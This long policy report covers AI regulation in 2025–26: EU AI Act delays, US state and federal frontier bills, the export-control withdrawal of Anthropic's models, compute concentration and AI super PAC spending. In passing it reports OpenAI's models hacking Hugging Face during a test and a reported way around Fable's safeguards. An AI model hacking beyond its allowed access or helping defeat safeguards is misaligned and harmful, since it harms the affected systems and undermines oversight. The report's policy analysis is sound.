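In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley. The high-risk duties would have begun six days later. Data Protection Report (2026) and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, set out the new timetable. With the parts that the EU left alone, the dates now in force are:

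- 2 February 2025: the original prohibitions, and a duty on companies to promote AI literacy among their staff.
- 2 August 2025: duties for makers of general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.
- 2 December 2026: two new prohibitions, and a duty to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text from systems that were on the market before August.
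- 2 December 2027: duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, originally due on 2 August 2027.

Data Protection Report attributes the delay to missing technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the Act, but the committee responsible for writing them had not finished. Legislators had named the dangerous uses years before anyone decided what a hiring tool, for example, would have to do to be acceptable.

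The postponement may also have had political causes. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, attribute Europe's general shift from safety towards competitiveness to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. The duties should apply once the committee finishes its work if standards were the only obstacle, but a second postponement is quite likely if pressure was the real cause.

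The Omnibus also softened the rule on AI literacy. Companies once had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of it, and now they have to support its development. But National Law Review warns against reading the amendment as a general pause. The EU tightened some rules at the same time, adding prohibitions on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, also gained a larger role in enforcement.

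The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the amendment took about eight months. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. This difference is a good argument for adopting a basic framework early and correcting it later, though the argument is weaker if the industry is likely to have more influence over the corrections than it had over the original.

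### American states act first

The first major American attempt to regulate frontier models was California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but wanted rules based on better evidence about where the technology was going.

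Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills after SB 1047 focused more on transparency and less on liability. Newsom signed one of these, Wiener's SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, fifteen months after the veto, and requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state stop a dangerous release. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

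Colorado's law of May 2024 was closer to the European high-risk rules and ran into more trouble. It was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Its requirements were due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed them to the end of June. Pillsbury reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court and that the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

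Colorado and the EU postponed rules that would have affected thousands of ordinary employers, banks and software suppliers. California's law, SB 53, applies to only a few developers and took effect on time. This gives some support to the idea that concentrated development makes regulation easier, since a legislature can impose duties on five companies without affecting everyone else. But SB 53 also requires much less of those companies than the European rules require of a company that supplies hiring tools, so the small number of firms may not be the main reason it avoided delay.

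### Federal attempts to override the states

The main dispute over AI law in Washington has been preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. A Senate committee then rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without federal safety rules to replace them. Concerns about entrenchment apply to such a long commitment too, because it makes a decision to wait hard to reverse.

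In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Ropes & Gray, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the administration still had to persuade courts or Congress to override them.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, administration officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI then began to take them seriously. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws about how developers build models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. Bullock considered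 it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the ban would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good.

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators had a draft by September that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws. Three months later, none of the three leading bills would override a stronger state law.

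### How the government withdrew a released model

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. The order directed agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers whose models crossed a threshold. Those developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

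Ten days later, Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, disappeared from the market worldwide. Görgen attributed this to the June order, but the official text grants no power to withdraw a model. Section 3(c) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

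The withdrawal resulted from a separate letter that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting the two models or making them available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

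The two sides, each with an interest in its own account, disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that, according to DW, included actively looking for security problems.

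The episode fits poorly with the simplest version of the timing claim, because the government removed two frontier models within hours, probably under a 2018 export control law that Congress had not designed for chatbots. However, Anthropic had launched them only three days earlier, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*, so hardly any business could have come to depend on them. The same order three years after launch would have done customers far more damage. The models also ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, and such an order would not have worked on an open-weight model after its release.

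Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but far from certain. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and the House had passed a bill in January to extend them to it. He noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. He argued that if officials are going to switch models on and off, Congress should give them standards and a defined process. Early legislation would then partly serve to restrain the government, which already has a crude power to stop a model and few rules about when to use it.

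The rest of the federal regime remained voluntary. The administration completed the testing scheme in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page accord with Trump, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluation of their models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called this approach "self-policing". In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An accord can take effect much sooner than a statute, but a company that breaks this one faces no legal penalty.

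### Three federal bills

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. They differ in how the power would work:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do, and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original bill of July would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
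- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but developers would need approval before they could release an advanced model. This is a licensing system.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and require human oversight of AI that does AI research.

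MONITOR and the July version of FRONTIER set different conditions for blocking a model. Under MONITOR's licensing system, a developer must wait for permission, so a regulator who is unsure about a new model could stop its release. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer could go ahead unless the government found an imminent catastrophe, so a regulator's uncertainty probably would not be enough to stop the release.

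Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, though emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. But Europe's experience suggests that a regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, so a shorter deadline might lead to another postponement.

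State laws have been useful drafts for federal ones. The July text of FRONTIER from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 had already used the same thresholds.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how hard it is to write rules straight after an incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in response to OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order developers to slow or shut down powerful systems after certain incidents. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. The Hugging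 Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

Congress has become bolder on paper since 2025, probably because the dangers of AI became more visible and more voters came to care. Callander's race between regulators and industry would lead one to expect Congress to become more timid as AI companies grow. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

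No frontier AI bill has become law. Democrats won both chambers, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump can veto what passes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts an "uphill battle". Lau and colleagues think states may move faster.

### From proposal to binding duty

The table shows the time from the first formal proposal to the date a duty began or will begin, and lists a few frontier models that companies released in between.

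| Rule | Proposal | Binding duty | Time | Some models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU prohibitions | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | GPT-4, o1 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | December 2022 | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months | GPT-4, o1, Claude Opus 4 |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | GPT-4, GPT-5, Fable 5 |
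| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | Just under 1 year | GPT-4.5, GPT-5 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Fable 5 |

California took almost 23 months, counting from the introduction of SB 1047, the failed bill that SB 53 built on. The state looks quickest if only SB 53 is counted. Even on the longer count, it moved much faster than the EU, which had to satisfy 27 governments and a parliament and was writing a far broader law.

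A law can stay relevant even after developers release many new models. A rule about hiring still applies when a better model appears, and California's law automatically covers new models if their training uses enough compute. A rule becomes outdated when it depends on something that developers soon change. For example, a compute threshold will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less compute.

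The date a law takes effect does not show when, or whether, anyone's behaviour changed. Leading developers had published safety plans before California required them, so SB 53 may have changed little on its first day. Firms may prepare for a duty years in advance, or ignore it after it begins. The European duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine the models' makers until a year later. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a security incident in May 2026 that OpenAI did not report to the AI Office, perhaps partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear.

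Measuring the effect of SB 53 would require a comparison with similar firms that the law does not cover. Its stricter duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but there are far too few frontier developers to learn much by comparing those just above that threshold with those just below it.

### International agreement and the use of crises

International efforts have produced organisations and principles more easily than enforceable limits. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped to found in July 2026, is meant to give the Global South more of a say in AI governance. On 30 November the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact is still only a proposal and would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent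 checks and beneficial uses of AI. Any limits on military AI would face the same kind of distrust that ruined the atomic talks of 1946.

In a March 2026 paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits can solve this. China will not let outsiders inspect its confidential models, and the United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty. They expect rapid agreement only when inaction becomes too damaging, most likely after a crisis such as a financial collapse or a loss of control over an AI system. Similarly, the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to new rules for banks.

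They recommend that governments prepare before a disaster by drafting treaties that states could adopt quickly, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Governments should also give AI safety institutes the authority to act in an emergency, build ways to shut models down, and set up private channels between rivals. A country without these preparations may still get new rules after a crisis, but those rules will probably be bad.

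This is a useful compromise between writing all the rules now and leaving them until later. It resembles Andrew McAfee's advice to build the capacity to respond, except that much of the legal text would already exist. The events of 2026 partly support it. Alarm over Mythos and the Hugging Face breach moved American politics further in eight months than years of warnings had, but did not produce a federal law or a treaty.

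The historical examples are also somewhat selective, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the response to COVID-19 was disjointed even though everyone could see the danger. Their plan can't help with a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond. Even in a smaller crisis, governments might struggle to find out what had happened. Private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, so Wilkinson and colleagues want them to start sharing it with governments before an emergency.

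## How concentrated AI development is

Some parts of the AI industry are much more concentrated than others, so the number of companies a government has to deal with depends on which part it wants to regulate. A chatbot usually runs on chips that one company designed and another manufactured, and the chatbot's developer may rent them from a third.

### Designing and making the chips

Nvidia is the largest designer of the chips that train and run AI. At the end of 2025 it accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google came second, mostly with chips it had designed for its own data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates such figures from company disclosures and analysts' reports.

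Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, give a higher figure for Nvidia, 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026. The two figures could both be right, because Stead and Hobbs measure the value of one quarter's sales, while Epoch AI measures the computing power of the chips sold so far. Measuring by value can raise Nvidia's share because its customers pay its profit margin, while Google pays only its suppliers for its own chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* prices the two companies' chips this way. Sales value is a better guide to who earns the profits, and computing power to who could train a large model.

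Nvidia's lead may be shrinking. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Manufacturing is more concentrated than design. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips of all kinds, according to Stead and Hobbs. Its share of AI chips is probably at least as high, since it manufactures for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Competition among those four therefore does not reduce their dependence on TSMC. The main exception is China's Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under American export controls and had about 6% of AI chips in 2025. TSMC depends on three makers of fast memory and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that etch the finest circuits.

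### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to its *Who owns the world's compute?*

Stead and Hobbs write that three of these companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of AI compute. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates. If it were true, Meta and Oracle would have less than 5% between them. But Meta's frontier AI lab alone was using about 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, presumably mostly on Meta's own chips, and Meta's advertising systems need AI chips too. The claim may come from confusing AI compute with cloud computing in general, which includes ordinary websites and storage. Brookings' *From open internet to open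 intelligence* (2026) puts three companies' share of that larger market at roughly two-thirds.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute rather than owning the chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies a company whose models compete with its own. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, likewise rents data centres to Anthropic and Google.

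The concentration by country is greater still. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Görgen was roughly right that two countries hold the infrastructure, but the United States has about seven times as much as China. Chinese companies own a little over 5% of the total by Epoch AI's count, which excludes smuggled chips. Those chips may have added about half as much again by the end of 2025.

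### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. With shares in percentages, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of a thousand equal firms scores 10. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one giant and four small firms scores higher than a market with five equal ones.

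Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
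| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

Five equal developers would score 2,000, so a score of 2,219 means the five are fairly evenly matched. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, here about 4.5. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, but even 2.5 million would raise the index only to about 2,450.

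The choice of market matters much more. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so these five developers were using less than a third of the total. The squares of their shares of that total add up to only 208. Including the other users would raise that figure somewhat, but the market could still look competitive. The narrow definition is closer to the right one for asking who can build a frontier model, although it leaves out the Chinese developers. To ask who can run AI at all, the broad definition is better.

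For the other layers, the largest firms' shares set a minimum for the index, because smaller firms can only add to it. TSMC makes 90% of advanced chips, so the index for manufacturing is at least 8,100. Nvidia's chips provide 66% of computing capacity, so the index for chip design is at least 4,356. Google owns a quarter of compute and the other four companies together own 46%, so the index for ownership is at least about 1,150. Concentration is therefore greatest in the physical supply chain, which the public rarely sees, and lower among the famous AI companies.

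### Why large firms have the advantage

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain the economics behind this pattern. Korinek also helped to organise *We Must Act Now*. A developer pays a very large fixed cost to train a model, a smaller one to adapt it to each use, and relatively little each time somebody uses it. For example, the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, which is $130 per user if a million people use it but $1.30 if 100 million do. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and answer medical questions, so a developer can recover the training cost in many markets.

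Rising training costs reduce the number of companies that a market of a given size can support. Suppose customers pay AI companies $10 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs each company $1 billion a year. At most ten companies can break even. If that $10 billion surplus doubles but the cost of staying at the frontier triples, at most six can. Korinek and Vipra do not know whether costs or revenues will grow faster, and the argument for a future monopoly depends heavily on this.

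Shortages of chips, data and researchers add to the advantage of firms that are already large. Many news sites block the programs that AI developers use to collect text, which helps companies that own data, such as Google with YouTube. Researchers prefer to work where there are plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

Ties between cloud companies and developers could strengthen the same firms. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud supplier while developing competing models of its own. They warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI. OpenAI has since found other suppliers, which reduces that danger. Korinek and Vipra also acknowledged that integration can lower prices, because a company that makes both the chips and the model adds a profit margin only once.

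Korinek and Vipra worry most that the market could tip, as several internet markets did after years of competition and losses. They think network effects are weaker for chatbots than for social media, since people gain little when a friend joins ChatGPT. But AI has a feedback loop that social media lacked, because a developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster and might pull further ahead each time.

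Their assumption that running a model costs little is out of date. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users. If every additional user needs a noticeable amount of hardware, size gives a developer less of a cost advantage than it gives an ordinary software company. Hardware owners benefit, though, because developers have to keep renting more hardware as they grow.

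The changes between drafts of Korinek and Vipra's paper also show how quickly an assessment of concentration can become outdated. In September 2023, when they wrote their first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had beaten the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra were describing "fierce competition". Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so the frontier was open to newcomers, at least those with a billionaire's backing.

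### How closely rivals follow

The lead in AI capability still changes hands. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general capability index, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but was three points behind it in software engineering. In October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came second with 55, ahead of the Google and OpenAI models on the list (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot promised to release the model's weights within two weeks.

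The closed models soon pulled away again. By early December the best of them led Kimi by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

The gap between closed and open-weight models is easier to interpret as a lag in time than as a difference in points. The lag runs from the day a closed model first reaches a score to the day an open-weight model matches it. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026.

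In October 2026, Epoch AI found a longer lag of six to seven months in cyberattack and cyberdefence skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months for an earlier Chinese model, down from a previous six to ten months. Epoch's range falls within AISI's newer one, so the estimates don't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk since.

The shortest estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are probably too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Moonshot's previous model did better on benchmarks than in practice and had learned partly from the outputs of Claude. If so,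 some of the progress in open-weight models depends on companies with closed models staying ahead. The comparisons also use models that the public can buy, which leaves out stronger models that Google and OpenAI have held back.

Even an eight-month lag is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law, and short for a company that hopes to charge monopoly prices. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

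Customers had been slow to take advantage of open-weight models. Brookings cites research in which closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the revenue figure covers May to September 2025 and comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese companies had made seven of them. Usage there has shifted, but OpenRouter's developers are not typical of the billion people who use ChatGPT.

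Open weights do not guarantee a wide choice of makers either. The newsletter Technically reports that between late 2023 and March 2026, 70% of the new models that developers built from existing ones started from Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The share for Meta's Llama fell from about 40% to 10% over the same period. France's Mistral also publishes weights, but Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft and Nvidia among its investors. Amazon, which makes Ergo, is one of the five companies that own most of the compute.

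### Why models spread and compute does not

Anyone can copy a model's weights for almost nothing, but every additional chip has to be manufactured. The file for Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, is about 1.56 terabytes, small enough for a portable drive. To run it, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips. At the Nvidia H100's 2022 launch price of $34,000 each, 64 chips would cost about $2.2 million.

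Smaller open models run on cheaper hardware but perform worse. In Mozilla's comparison, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the best one that fits on a single server is 10 points below the top, and the best one for a single chip is 23 points below. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models for a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year, so individuals can eventually own what was once state of the art. People who want the best open model today will still mostly have to rent the hardware.

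Firms that run open-weight models may well rent the computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all host such models. A firm that replaces Claude with Kimi can therefore end up paying the same cloud company as before. It gains some independence, because it can move the model to another host and the developer can't switch it off. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers couldn't move the model elsewhere.

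New compute capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, after growing about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI's data centres used about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The five largest owners of compute have so far increased their share, though growth could in principle make room for new owners.

High costs help explain why. Investment in AI computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June, the five largest owners' spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. Companies that spend more than they take in need loans or savings, and few newcomers have either on this scale. But heavy spending can also weaken a company, and those with large market shares today could be left with large debts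 if demand for AI disappoints.

### Market share and political power

ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines, so its market scores 10,000, the maximum, on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration. Yet the United States and its allies decide which countries may buy them. Governments can therefore control sales of a company's most important product even when the company has a monopoly.

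Stead and Hobbs also treat acquiring power through AI and using it to disempower people as separate steps. They follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one wants even when others resist. The figures for chips and compute concern only part of the first step.

Nvidia's case shows why the second step needs different evidence. In April 2025 the American government extended its export controls to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China, and later that year it partly loosened the rules. Nvidia's size may have helped change officials' minds, or they may have decided that the controls were harming American interests. Its market share would have been the same in either case, so telling the two apart would require knowing what the company asked for, whom it persuaded, and what officials would have done without its influence.

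## What AI companies have done in politics, and what has checked them

US election law requires groups that buy advertising for or against federal candidates to report it to the Federal Election Commission, so the midterm elections of November 2026 produced the first large public record of AI money in politics. Most of the attention went to two rival networks of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

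### Two networks, both with AI money

The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to promote light regulation and a single national rulebook for AI. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments. Public First, a network that started a few months later, supports stricter rules. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

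Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's non-profit had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), but it barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections, as Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). This restriction probably matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money. Voters cannot easily find out who else paid, because the non-profit does not disclose its donors, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

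CNBC found that the networks' policies differ less than their rivalry suggests. Both accept some regulation and disagree mostly about whether federal law should override state laws. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, told KERA News (2026) that the fight mirrors the commercial competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. So a win for Public First is a poor example of voters defeating AI companies' money, even if it leads to stricter rules.

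Press reports give very different totals for the two networks, mostly because they count different things:

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $44 million | Both networks, to the end of June | CNBC |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan, from White's tracker |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, whole campaign | NDTV Profit |
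| More than $63 million | Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

The last two figures add up to about $117 million, well above the $79 million in White's tracker. The tracker covers only congressional races, while the networks' own totals probably include other spending. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida.

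None of these totals includes all of the industry's spending. Meta committed $45 million to one super PAC and $65 million to two others, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that more than $20 million had gone to state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Elon Musk's $445 million was far more than either AI network spent.

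### The Bores primary in New York

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. When he ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future tried to make an example of him. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, the group seems to have copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown's defeat was a warning to other politicians not to oppose the industry.

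Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir and for taking donations from its employees, although the group itself counted Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale among its backers. It spent a little over $8 million against Bores, and groups that favour AI regulation spent more than $19 million supporting him. In June he lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, with most of the votes counted.

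Reported spending on the race ranges from $21.3 million to more than $27 million. Sledge's lower figure covers only the two networks. Transformer's higher figure adds $3.3 million from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen and $2.5 million from a group with money from AI workers and supporters of AI safety. Public First's share is reported as either just over $13 million or about $15 million. Transformer gives the lower number, which is for one of the network's committees, so the higher one may include spending by the rest of the network.

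Lasher was always the favourite, so his win may not be a victory for Leading the Future. He had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and Michael Bloomberg, who put at least $10 million behind him. On the prediction market Kalshi, Lasher's chance of winning was 61% when Leading the Future entered the race and 68% the day before the vote, while Bores's rose from 10% to 31%. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the backlash to the attacks had lifted Bores. He may be right, but Bores also had $19 million of help, and the two effects cannot be separated on the evidence of one race.

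Leading the Future gained little in policy, because Lasher had himself co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a halt to building data centres. In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either of the two AI companies that had shown strong interest in the seat.

The attack also hurt the network. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the network's named donors, said through a spokesman that he would not give again. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. AI companies compete hard for skilled researchers, so their employees can restrain them in a way that voters in a single district cannot.

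### The Senate race in South Carolina

Senator Lindsey Graham died in July 2026, and his sister Darline Graham, who had never held elected office, was appointed to his seat. With President Trump's support, she then won a ten-candidate Republican primary. The result angered many Republicans who had preferred Ralph Norman, a more conservative congressman, according to *SC elects first Democrat to US Senate in 28 years* (Wilson and Adcox, 2026). Some of Norman's supporters urged voters to write in his name in November, and his son endorsed the Democrat, Annie Andrews, a paediatrician.

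Andrews campaigned mostly on the cost of living and health care, but she also called her opponent "Data Center Darline". On a website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), her campaign told voters that a pro-AI super PAC with Brockman among its donors had spent over $1.1 million on Graham. Andrews had 50.6% of the vote when the Associated Press called the race, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

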